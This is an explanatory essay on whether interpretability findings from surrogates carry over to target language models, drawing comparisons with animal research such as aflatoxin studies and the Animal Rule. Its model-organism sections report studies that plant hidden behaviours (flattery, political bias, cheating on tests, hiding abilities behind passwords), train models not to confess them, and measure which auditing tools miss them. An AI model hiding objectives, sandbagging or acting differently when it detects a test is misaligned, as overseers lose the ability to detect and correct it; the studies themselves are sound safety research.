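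Venkatesh also found that disabling one head ruined Qwen's performance on this task, while ruining it in the Pythia models took disabling two to five. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen's attention design, in which several heads share some of their parts. This sharing makes the counts hard to compare, since disabling a shared part in Qwen affects six or seven heads at once. The first layer of the larger Qwen models was also essential for recalling facts, so removing it may disrupt their processing in general rather than a circuit for names. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

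### Models trained to be simple

Another approach is to train a surrogate that is easy to interpret from the start, then connect it to an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

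The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. Early units detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

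A circuit in one sparse model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is useful evidence because the team derived the failure from the surrogate's mechanism before testing for it. But a dense model might fail on long lists for another reason.

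To connect a sparse model to a particular dense one, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model together with a set of bridges. Before every attention and MLP layer, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's vector into the sparse model's, and another part translates it back. The loss has four terms:

loss = prediction loss + translation error + KL(dense → sparse) + KL(sparse → dense)

The first term trains the sparse model to predict text, and the second makes the translations accurate. In the third, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the resulting vector, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The fourth does the reverse. The third and fourth are KL terms that penalise any difference between the combined model's predictions and the dense model's own. Each combined model switches only once, because training on every possible mixture of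 layers would take too much compute.

The team tried this on a dense model with four layers. They gave it code containing a string in double quotes and chose a unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They calculated the change that would make the unit respond as it does to single quotes, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

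These tests show that two hand-picked units in the sparse models correspond to directions in the dense model that affect its output as expected, but not that the dense model computes those directions with the same circuit. The approach would also be hard to scale, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, but have not yet tried it.

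The circuits may also misrepresent the sparse models. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. By comparison, a circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about ten units.

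In another test, the correct pronoun depended on the first of two names, but the search for circuits used only sentences that paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names were male or both were female. The full sparse model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have been using a different method from the circuits. Drori attributes the failures to the search, not to sparse training. Drori's version also set the discarded units to zero instead of to their average values, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful, so the results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong.

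Researchers can also start with an ordinary model and train it further to make it sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports doing this to the attention layers of GPT-2. The new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40% to 50%. The aim was a simpler model rather than a faithful copy, so this was not a failure by the study's own standard. But researchers still need to check GPT-2 itself before concluding that it contained a circuit found in the simplified model.

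## Models trained to misbehave as test subjects

Researchers know which fault they planted in a model organism, so they can use the organism to score detection tools. They give it to people or programs that don't know what the fault is and count how often each tool helps them find it.

### How to plant a behaviour

Most researchers start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a specialised dataset. Some use demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Others use synthetic documents, which are invented articles or reports that describe the behaviour, and the model learns to act as they describe. Less often, researchers use preference data, which pairs a response that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't, and apply direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model favour the first.

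For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The organisms covered 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained some organisms on 3,000 demonstrations of the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model named PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, then told these organisms that they were PRISM-4.

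Many of these organisms admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its aims. The team therefore trained them further not to confess. The milder version of this training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter version also penalised confessions.

A 2026 post by a member of Arcadia Impact's alignment team, *on model organisms 1*, compares the *AuditBench* models to animal models of disease, such as mice bred to develop cancer. Unlike many patients, these mice usually get tumours while young and otherwise healthy. Researchers likewise create an AI model organism by quickly inducing one condition in a model that was working normally. But AI researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can rerun something close to the training process they suspect of causing a problem.

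### Early success in finding planted behaviours

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model organism in an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

People can play this kind of game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an investigator agent, a language model that questions the organism, uses one extra tool and then submits ten guesses. They ran it 16 times for each combination of organism and tool.

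Success depended heavily on how the organism was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on organisms trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on organisms trained on demonstrations with the stricter concealment training. Tools that read the model's internal vectors raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier organisms, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stricter training. A researcher who had built only one kind of organism could have concluded either that these tools help or that they hinder, depending on which kind it was.

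### Traces of narrow training

One reason for the early success may be that fine-tuning on a single subject marks a model in a way that ordinary training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and compared their vectors in the middle layer:

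dⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the organism − hⱼ in the original)

Here hⱼ is the residual stream at token position j, and the average runs over all the texts. The researchers used only the first five positions. They then translated each difference d into words. They also added d to the organism's vectors while it generated text, to see how the text changed.

The differences reflected the planted behaviour even though the web text was unrelated to it. For one organism trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference to another organism, trained to express a love of cats, and asked it for a joke about a barista, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of organism and the model.

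An investigator agent with this information and up to five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. For finer details, the figures were 30% and 1%. The agent that had the differences identified the general subject for 82% even without asking any questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking regardless of the text. To test this, they removed the trace from three models by restoring the original model's values along direction d. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better.

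The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. A product that picked up a bad habit during this training would therefore probably lack the clue that made the model organisms easy to investigate. This is a problem of construct validity, because the organisms got their habits from thousands of examples on one subject, and a product is unlikely to acquire a habit that way.

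Minder and colleagues suggested diluting the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially one of the Llama models. The task may therefore have become harder partly because the trained behaviour was weaker.

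### One behaviour, seven recipes

To separate the effect of the training recipe from the strength of the behaviour, researchers need model organisms that misbehave equally often but learned to do so in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them using three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

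The researchers planted each quirk with seven recipes. Six fine-tuned a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preferences, using each type of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, was meant to be more realistic. They reran the preference training that had helped turn OLMo 2, a fully open model, into an assistant, and altered or added less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 preference pairs to mix the quirk into the ordinary data.

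Using all seven recipes for three quirks on two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, gives 42 organisms. The rest are repeats that tested either the order of the training data (14) or a different source of data for the submarine quirk (5). All the organisms have about a billion parameters.

The researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training until organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. On 435 relevant prompts, the OLMo organisms gave false baking facts in 23% to 31% of responses and favoured Italian food in 9% to 15%. The submarine organisms in the main analysis mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of responses, compared with 21% for the original model. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. The team left the submarine organisms trained on documents out of the main analysis because an investigator could often guess the quirk from the OLMo versions' ordinary answers.

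They then tried four detection methods, all of which compared the organism's vectors with those of an earlier version of the model:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to describe vectors in words receives the difference between the two models |
| Steering | Researchers add the difference to the organism's vectors, and an investigator reads the resulting text |
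| Logit lens | The model's own final step turns the difference at some layer into probabilities for words |
| Jacobian lens | Like the logit lens, with a correction for how later layers would change the vector |

The logit lens results for the submarine quirk show how much depends on the recipe. The scores in the last two columns are the total probability that the lens gave to words relevant to the quirk, for organisms built from OLMo:

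| Recipe | Responses mentioning submarines | Lens score, second-last layer | Lens score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preferences | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Preferences, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Preferences only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the organism trained only on demonstrations scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, the same organism scored lowest of the five. A benchmark that used only this organism could make the lens look excellent or useless, depending on which layer the researcher examined.

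These scores also overstate how well the lens works, because the judge that picked out the relevant words already knew the quirk. An auditor without that knowledge has a harder job. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with an organism trained to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. One tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

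Without the earlier version of the model for comparison, the lens found almost nothing. The organism that had scored 68.7% scored about 0.001% at the same layer. Szablewski and colleagues point out that auditors of the most advanced models often have no natural reference model.

### Teaching the quirk to a second model

The team also used distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Each organism served as a teacher, as did an ordinary model that was only instructed to show the quirk. The students were clean copies of the other base model, so Gemma learned from OLMo and vice versa. Training with and without unrelated data produced 96 students in total. The researchers again tried to match each student to its teacher in how often it showed the quirk.

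The activation oracle was much less successful on the students. Its accuracy here is how often an investigator who read its descriptions named the right quirk:

| Organisms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained directly | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated preferences | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
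| Students of organisms fine-tuned on preferences | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated organisms | 4.8% |

The scores for the two hardest groups are close to noise. The researchers ran the judge for one quirk on organisms with a different quirk and estimated that errors alone could produce scores of up to about 6% at one of the layers.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves a signature along with the quirk. A student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may learn the quirk without the signature. But quirks were relatively easy to detect in students of the models that had only received instructions, so distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Those students are hard to compare with the rest because some also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers.

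Diluting the data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo, dilution made the oracle substantially less accurate in two, more accurate in two, and left its accuracy about the same in four. Matching the strength of the behaviour may explain part of the difference. To reach a similar rate of false baking facts, the organism with diluted preference data trained on 13,504 examples and the undiluted one on 2,688, so the diluted organism saw more baking examples as well as more unrelated ones. The dilution data also contained many duplicates, which the team discovered only afterwards.

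Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the baking quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps between recipes. But the ranking of recipes often changed with the quirk, the detection method or the base model, so a developer can't correct for a recipe that makes detection easier by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Since the organisms are small and their quirks harmless, the results don't establish how large the differences would be for deception in a much bigger model.

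### Making organisms more realistic

Model organisms that misbehave equally often can still differ in other ways. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that an organism should also keep its general abilities, reason naturally and have natural-looking internal vectors. They compared eleven earlier projects on model organisms. All had reported how often the organism showed its behaviour, but only one had fully reported whether the organism's vectors looked natural, and none had fully reported its ability to chat.

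They measure ability with standard tests of knowledge and conversation. For natural reasoning, they show a judge written solutions to mathematics problems from the organism and from the base model it was trained from. The organism gets the top score if the judge can tell which model wrote a solution only half the time, which is no better than chance. For natural vectors, they use Minder and colleagues' method and count how many of the decoded words relate to the planted behaviour, which ideally is none.

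To meet these standards, they blend the organism's weights with those of the base model:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

A q of 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and a q of 0 gives back the base model. One organism was trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients. Its bias stayed about as strong when q was lowered to 0.8, but became too weak to use at 0.6 and below. Over the range that Wang and colleagues tested, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's level as q fell.

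They also found that DPO preserved more of the base model's abilities than training directly on the biased answers. They advise against mixing in chat data, which made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Organisms trained with one chat dataset used bullet-point lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the base model. This advice seems to contradict Minder and colleagues', but Wang and colleagues' medical organisms had almost no trace to remove. Checking for a trace before diluting the data makes more sense than diluting it by default.

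More realistic organisms are sometimes easier to audit. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In their own medical organisms, the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias when the organism had better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a gender bias when the organism was better at conversation (−0.40). Damage from training can therefore make a tool look either better or worse than it is.

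These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could learn to score well on the measures without making organisms any more realistic. The measures also use the base model as the standard of realism, so a model that had picked up a bias during ordinary training might score as unnatural.

### What a failed detection is worth

Some researchers argue that model organisms don't need to be realistic if they are hard enough, because a safety method that works on a harder case than the real one should also work on the real one. Ward (2026), in *three types of model organism*, calls these worst-case organisms and gives the example of models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Ward also counts the *AuditBench* models among them.

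The argument fails if the model organism is harder to audit in one respect but easier in another. The *AuditBench* models resist direct questions, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may make them easier to audit than models in which a bad behaviour arose more diffusely. They could be a worst case for an auditor who only asks questions but easy for one who inspects vectors.

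A commenter on Ward's post makes the more modest claim that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never show that none does. This is a good reason to keep using them to test detection tools. If a tool misses a behaviour in an organism full of traces, its users have little reason to trust it on a subtler case. Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on twelve of their Gemma organisms, using prompts unrelated to the quirks, and only one scored above the noise (0.062 against 0.057).

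A tool's failure to find a behaviour also needs checking. The tool may have missed it because training had damaged the organism, like the one that could answer only yes or no, or because the researchers used a poor version of the tool. The sparse autoencoder result comes from one set of features at one layer of a small model. A miss is more informative when another method finds the behaviour in the same organism, because that shows the behaviour was there to find. One *AuditBench* behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. None of the tools that read internal vectors helped the agent discover this. When a different tool made the organisms write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote as users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the organisms with the milder concealment training.

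A success is more convincing if it recurs in model organisms built in independent ways, as Ward and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend. Student models distilled from preference-trained organisms are easy to add because they don't require rerunning a developer's training, and they are about as hard to interpret as integrated organisms. But several organisms made from the same data may share a signature, in which case they are no more independent than two similar mouse models.

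Researchers can also alter a realistic training process and see what behaviour emerges, without choosing it in advance. Ward calls the resulting models natural organisms. Their faults are more likely to share a cause with those of a real product, but the researchers no longer know exactly what a detection tool should find.

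## How a finding can be carried from surrogate to target

If a detection tool finds the planted faults in a set of model organisms, its users know how well it works on those organisms. They need a further reason to expect it to work as well on a deployed model, just as toxicologists need one to think that a chemical that gives rats cancer may also harm people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation. Trott reviews Steel's book on the subject, *Across the Boundaries*, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

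The easiest approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't, which Steel calls simple induction. Oddly, the inference becomes easier to justify the less researchers know about the surrogate and the target, because they can point to fewer differences. Simple induction also gives no guidance once someone finds a difference.

Cancer tests in rodents show how weak simple induction can be. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1995) reports that rats and mice gave the same result for only 70% of the chemicals tested. In one set of tests, rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in people. Twenty chemicals is a small sample, but at that rate a positive result in rats is almost no evidence by itself. Even if rats never missed a human carcinogen, a positive result would multiply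 the odds that a chemical causes cancer in people by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

Researchers could make a stronger case for extrapolation by showing that the same mechanism operates in both species, but they would again face the extrapolator's circle. If they knew the target's mechanism well enough to make the comparison, they might not need the surrogate.

### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and people

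Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the surrogate, then compare the surrogate with the target only at steps where a difference would change the conclusion. The main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on food crops. Population studies link it to liver cancer, but the link could have another explanation, and it would be unethical to test this by feeding people aflatoxin.

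Animal experiments on aflatoxin gave conflicting results. It causes liver cancer in rats, but Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025) report in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* that a standard strain of mice developed no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion. In rainbow trout, 70% of those fed a diet containing 8 parts per billion developed liver tumours within a year.

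Aflatoxin does little harm until liver enzymes turn it into a reactive molecule called an epoxide. The epoxide can bind to DNA and cause mutations that lead to cancer, unless the liver first neutralises it by attaching a protective molecule, glutathione. The table combines Eaton and colleagues' figures for the first step with rankings from *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* for the second and from a recent review, *Aflatoxin B1*, for the third:

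| Step | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the epoxide (human liver = 1) | About 5 | About 3 | 1 |
| Neutralising it with glutathione | Most | Intermediate | Least |
| DNA damage in cultured liver cells | Less than rat | Most | Less than rat |

The second step protects mice, which would seem the most vulnerable of the three if judged by the first step alone. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation* reports that mice become sensitive to aflatoxin's liver toxicity when researchers delete the gene for their main neutralising enzyme. In rats, drugs that increase a similar enzyme protect against the cancer. People vary naturally at this step. According to *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food*, several studies of exposed populations found a higher risk of liver cancer only in people who lacked a working gene for one of these enzymes.

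People therefore resemble rats at the step that best explains why rats and mice differ, and researchers learned this without giving anyone aflatoxin. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains how such evidence fits together. Animal experiments can firmly establish a cause, but not in humans, and population studies of humans can't easily rule out other causes. Evidence of a shared mechanism connects the two kinds of study and makes the conclusion stronger than either could alone.

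The size of the risk is harder to carry over. Steel cites evidence of more DNA damage in people than in rats, which would make the effect in rats a minimum estimate for people. Trott notes that this evidence compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats. In *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023) cultured cells from all three species and found the most damage in the rat cells. That comparison was also uneven, because the rodent cells were fresh and the human cells had been frozen.

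### When one step is enough

Comparing a late step can save researchers from checking the earlier ones. DNA damage happens after the liver has made the epoxide and had a chance to neutralise it, so a difference in either process should change the amount of damage. The ideal step to compare is a bottleneck, meaning that once its state is fixed, earlier steps have no further effect on later ones. Researchers then need to compare only the bottleneck and the steps after it.

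Researchers also have to compare the right property of the surrogate and the target. Aflatoxin tends to replace a G–C pair in DNA with a T–A pair. *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* describes this pattern in exposed human cells and in liver tumours from a part of China where people eat contaminated food. The tumours that researchers managed to produce in mice had a similar but more varied pattern. The species differ mainly in how easily the damage occurs, so comparing only the kind of mutation would make mice look like a good surrogate.

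Comparing surrogate and target at a late step is also not enough if the cause can reach the outcome by another route. TGN1412, the antibody that nearly killed six volunteers, acts on a receptor whose outer part is identical in monkeys and people, so a comparison at that step found no difference. But one type of immune cell has the receptor in people but not in monkeys, and these cells may have driven the reaction. Philosophers call this masking, where a second mechanism cancels or changes the effect of the one researchers know about. Tracing the known mechanism more carefully would not have revealed the second one.

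The dose can change the mechanism too. Eaton and colleagues report that at a low concentration, one enzyme makes more than 95% of the epoxide in preparations of human liver. At about a hundred times that concentration, a different enzyme takes over. Many experiments used even higher concentrations, so they pointed to the wrong enzyme for the low amounts in people's diets.

### The objection from evolution

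LaFollette and Shanks accept that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people, but deny that animal studies are a good way to test those hypotheses. A test would require that the animal and the human share causes, that these causes are connected to the finding, and that no other differences between the two affect it. They argue that evolution gives us reason to expect such differences, because species often perform the same function in different ways.

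LaFollette and Shanks call it the "modeller's functional fallacy" to infer a shared mechanism from a shared function. For example, people, rats and pigs all dispose of phenol, a toxic chemical, but they differ in how much they use each of two chemical routes. People process 80% of it by the first route and 12% by the second. Rats process 45% by the first and 40% by the second, while pigs process 95% by the second.

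A finding may not carry over even when the surrogate and target share many mechanisms. Suppose the surrogate has mechanisms a, b, c, d and e, and the target has a, b, c, x and y. A finding about a, b and c carries over only if they work independently of the rest. LaFollette and Shanks rarely expect this in organisms, because the parts of an organism interact so much.

One reply to LaFollette and Shanks is that they demand too much. *Models and mechanisms*, which proposes comparative process tracing, assumes that surrogate and target differ in ways that matter and looks for extrapolations that work despite those differences. Both sides cite the difference between rats and mice in their response to aflatoxin. LaFollette and Shanks take it to show that close relatives can respond differently, while Steel argues that it helps researchers choose the rat as the surrogate.

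Another reply, which Green attributes to the philosopher Marcel Weber, is that basic mechanisms inside cells are often alike across species even when larger abilities differ. For example, researchers have studied the side effects of cholesterol-lowering statins in yeast, which doesn't make cholesterol but has a similar chemical pathway. Experiments on human cells confirmed the most general result.

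A failed extrapolation can also be useful, as it was in the development of statins. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and its developer nearly abandoned it. Akira Endo and colleagues found that rat livers responded by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks, which cancelled the effect. This implied that compactin should work in species without that response, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys.

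These replies are convincing for claims about a particular step that researchers can check in human cells or tissue. They are much less convincing for a claim that a new drug is safe for the whole person, because the danger may come from a mechanism nobody has thought to compare.

### A target that researchers can open

Anthropic's researchers can copy Claude, record everything inside it and change any part, which no toxicologist can do with people. The circle is therefore much less of a problem for a replacement model. Researchers can use the model as LaFollette and Shanks think animals can be used, as a source of hypotheses to test in the target.

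Consider the claim that features for the word "Digital" activate features for the letter D, which help the 18-layer research model complete its acronym with "DAG". The table breaks this into steps:

| Step | In the replacement model | In the original | Could they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives information about "Digital" | Features read the residual stream | MLP neurons read the same stream | Not in what they receive, once the error terms are added |
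| It writes the result back | Features add fixed vectors | Neurons add theirs | Yes |
| Attention moves it to the end of the prompt | Copied heads with a frozen pattern | The same heads with a free pattern | Yes, if a change redirects attention |
| It becomes information about the letter D | More features | More neurons | Yes |
| The score for "DAG" rises | The original's own final step | The same | Not in the final step itself |

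Since the researchers built the surrogate, they know where it can differ from the original model. When they reversed the "Digital" features in the original model, the signals for D and DA became weaker, as the graph predicted. This supports the link from "Digital" to D. But the vector they reversed came from the transcoder, so the test doesn't show that the original model's neurons write that vector as a unit. A more direct test would be to replace "Digital" in the prompt with "Medical" and check whether the real MLP outputs change in the predicted direction.

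The final answer alone would be a poor test of the claim because "Digital" also connects directly to the output. The score for "DAG" could therefore fall even if the D features did nothing. To separate the two routes, researchers could reverse the "Digital" features while holding the D features at their normal level. If the DA features kept their strength, the "Digital" features must affect them through the D features. Researchers should also repeat the test with attention unfrozen.

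The residual stream, taken across all positions, is a bottleneck of sorts in a transformer, because in a single pass the later layers receive everything from the earlier ones through it. But a single feature is only a small part of that stream. A cross-layer transcoder also bypasses the bottleneck by writing directly to later layers, as the lookup table for the XOR problem did. Two models can therefore have identical streams at one layer and still differ in how they produce the next.

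Researchers must still check a surrogate's findings in the original model, but the surrogate helps them choose what to check, since nobody could test every combination of millions of units. They can also check a random sample of the surrogate's connections and estimate how many of the others would hold. If 90 out of 100 passed, the true share would probably be between about 83% and 94%, for prompts of the same kind. The estimate would be worthless if researchers tested only the connections that looked most promising. Biomedical researchers can't try a random sample of animal findings on patients, so they can't make such an estimate.

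### Targets that are closed, unbuilt or untested

An outsider studying a closed model can usually compare only its output with the surrogate's, but output can still provide evidence about mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend mapping where a model fails and looking for behaviour typical of a particular algorithm. The bracket error that Gao and colleagues predicted from their sparse model, and then found in ordinary models, may be an example. But comparing a late step such as output is useful only if different mechanisms would produce different results there.

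Studying more open models is of limited help. Agreement between very different species is useful evidence because results from them are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But language models share a basic design and much of their training text, so they may share errors too. Trott adds that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models. Larger models trained on more data may come to represent the world in similar ways, according to one hypothesis. If so, their mechanisms might converge too, but an outsider can't check this inside a closed model.

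A future model has no outputs to compare yet, but researchers can compare the training that might produce a fault with the training they used to plant it in a model organism. Minder and colleagues' work can be read as such a comparison, since narrow fine-tuning left a trace inside the organisms that ordinary chat training mostly did not. This difference gave a reason to doubt one extrapolation. Justifying an extrapolation is harder, because a single important difference is enough to cast doubt on it.

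The circle is also harder to escape for inputs nobody has tried, even when researchers have full access to the target. A model might handle an ordinary request and a strangely encoded one by different mechanisms, just as the mechanisms differ for aflatoxin at high and low doses. Researchers can run any prompt they think of, but they can't list every prompt users will write.

The target may also change when researchers act on what they learn. Steel describes an irrigation project in Malaysia that let villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Poor villagers gained at first, but landowners then began renting harvesting machines to clear the fields in time, and demand for labourers fell. An accurate study of the village before the project would have missed this. Similarly, training a language model to stop using a feature changes its weights, which suppressing the feature during one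 run does not, and a transcoder fitted to the old weights may no longer be accurate.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Shared ancestry gives biologists a reason to expect similarities they haven't measured. If a trait is common among related species, their common ancestor probably had it, and other descendants may have kept it. A transcoder and its target share no ancestry. Researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the target's MLP outputs, so a match on those outputs shows mainly that training worked. A match on something training didn't reward, such as the response to a disturbance, is better evidence that the two are similar. The attention layers of a replacement model, however, are exact copies of the target's, a closer match than exists between any two species.

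The contrast is less sharp for engineered animals. Green describes mice with altered genes or human-like immune systems, designed to remove known differences between mice and patients. Such a mouse, like a transcoder, is built to resemble its target in a chosen respect, so it is unsurprising when it does.

Biologists also have a firmer basis for deciding what the steps are. The aflatoxin epoxide is a molecule that different laboratories can detect by different methods. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a neural network into parts, and that the best way depends on what researchers want to explain or control. Two teams that divide the target differently could therefore disagree about whether it shares a step with its surrogate.

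Networks have a large advantage in repeatability. A doctor can't give the same patient a drug and a placebo at the same time, so trials compare groups and estimate an average effect. With a model's weights and fixed settings, researchers can run one prompt twice, changing a single feature the second time, and see the effect of that change on that prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions to identify claims that go beyond their evidence. The ranking starts with what tends to occur together, then moves to what happens after an intervention, and finally to what would have happened otherwise in a particular case. The last kind of question is unusually easy to answer for networks. But each answer covers only one prompt, so repeatability improves internal validity far more than external validity.

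A language model may also behave differently when its prompt contains signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format. Toxicologists hardly face this problem, because a rat's liver doesn't process aflatoxin differently just because the rat is in an experiment, although stress and laboratory food can affect the result. Small cues can matter a great deal to a language model, as with the models that hide an ability until they receive a password. If signs of a test have a similar effect, a surrogate could match the target at every step on the test prompts and still fail to predict how the target behaves with real users. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Researchers would need prompts that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a way to find and switch off the part of the model that responds to signs of a test.

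## When medicine accepts evidence from a surrogate

Drug regulators usually let a developer start testing a drug in people on the strength of good results in animals, but they don't accept those results as proof that the drug helps people. In the United States, the developer sends its laboratory and animal data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers judge whether the drug is reasonably safe to try. To sell the drug, the developer must normally show in controlled human trials that patients benefit.

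Developers also use animal data to choose the first human dose. Under FDA guidance from 2005, they find the highest dose that did not harm the animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by at least ten. For a rat, the conversion divides the dose per kilogram by about six. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, the human equivalent is about 8, and the first volunteers should receive no more than 0.8.

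That margin would not have protected the volunteers who received TGN1412. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing that by about three to convert it to a human dose, then applying the margin, would have allowed a first dose of about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram. The volunteers nearly died after receiving 0.1. European regulators now advise developers of high-risk drugs to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, estimated partly from tests on human cells.

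### The Animal Rule

Some drugs cannot be tested for effectiveness in humans. It would be unethical to expose volunteers to nerve gas to test an antidote, and real attacks are too rare and chaotic to study. The FDA therefore created an exception, usually called the Animal Rule, that lets it approve such drugs based on animal evidence of effectiveness (FDA, 2002).

According to FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals*, the exception covers only drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* excludes any drug that could be approved by another route, so a developer can't use the rule just because human trials would be slow or expensive.

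The animal evidence must also meet four conditions:

| Condition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it | The drug might help animals through a mechanism that people lack |
| The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as people do, unless a single species is a very well-understood model | The result might be peculiar to one species |
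| The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness | The drug might improve a measurement without helping the patient |
| Data from animals and people allow the developer to choose an effective human dose | Species absorb and break down drugs differently |

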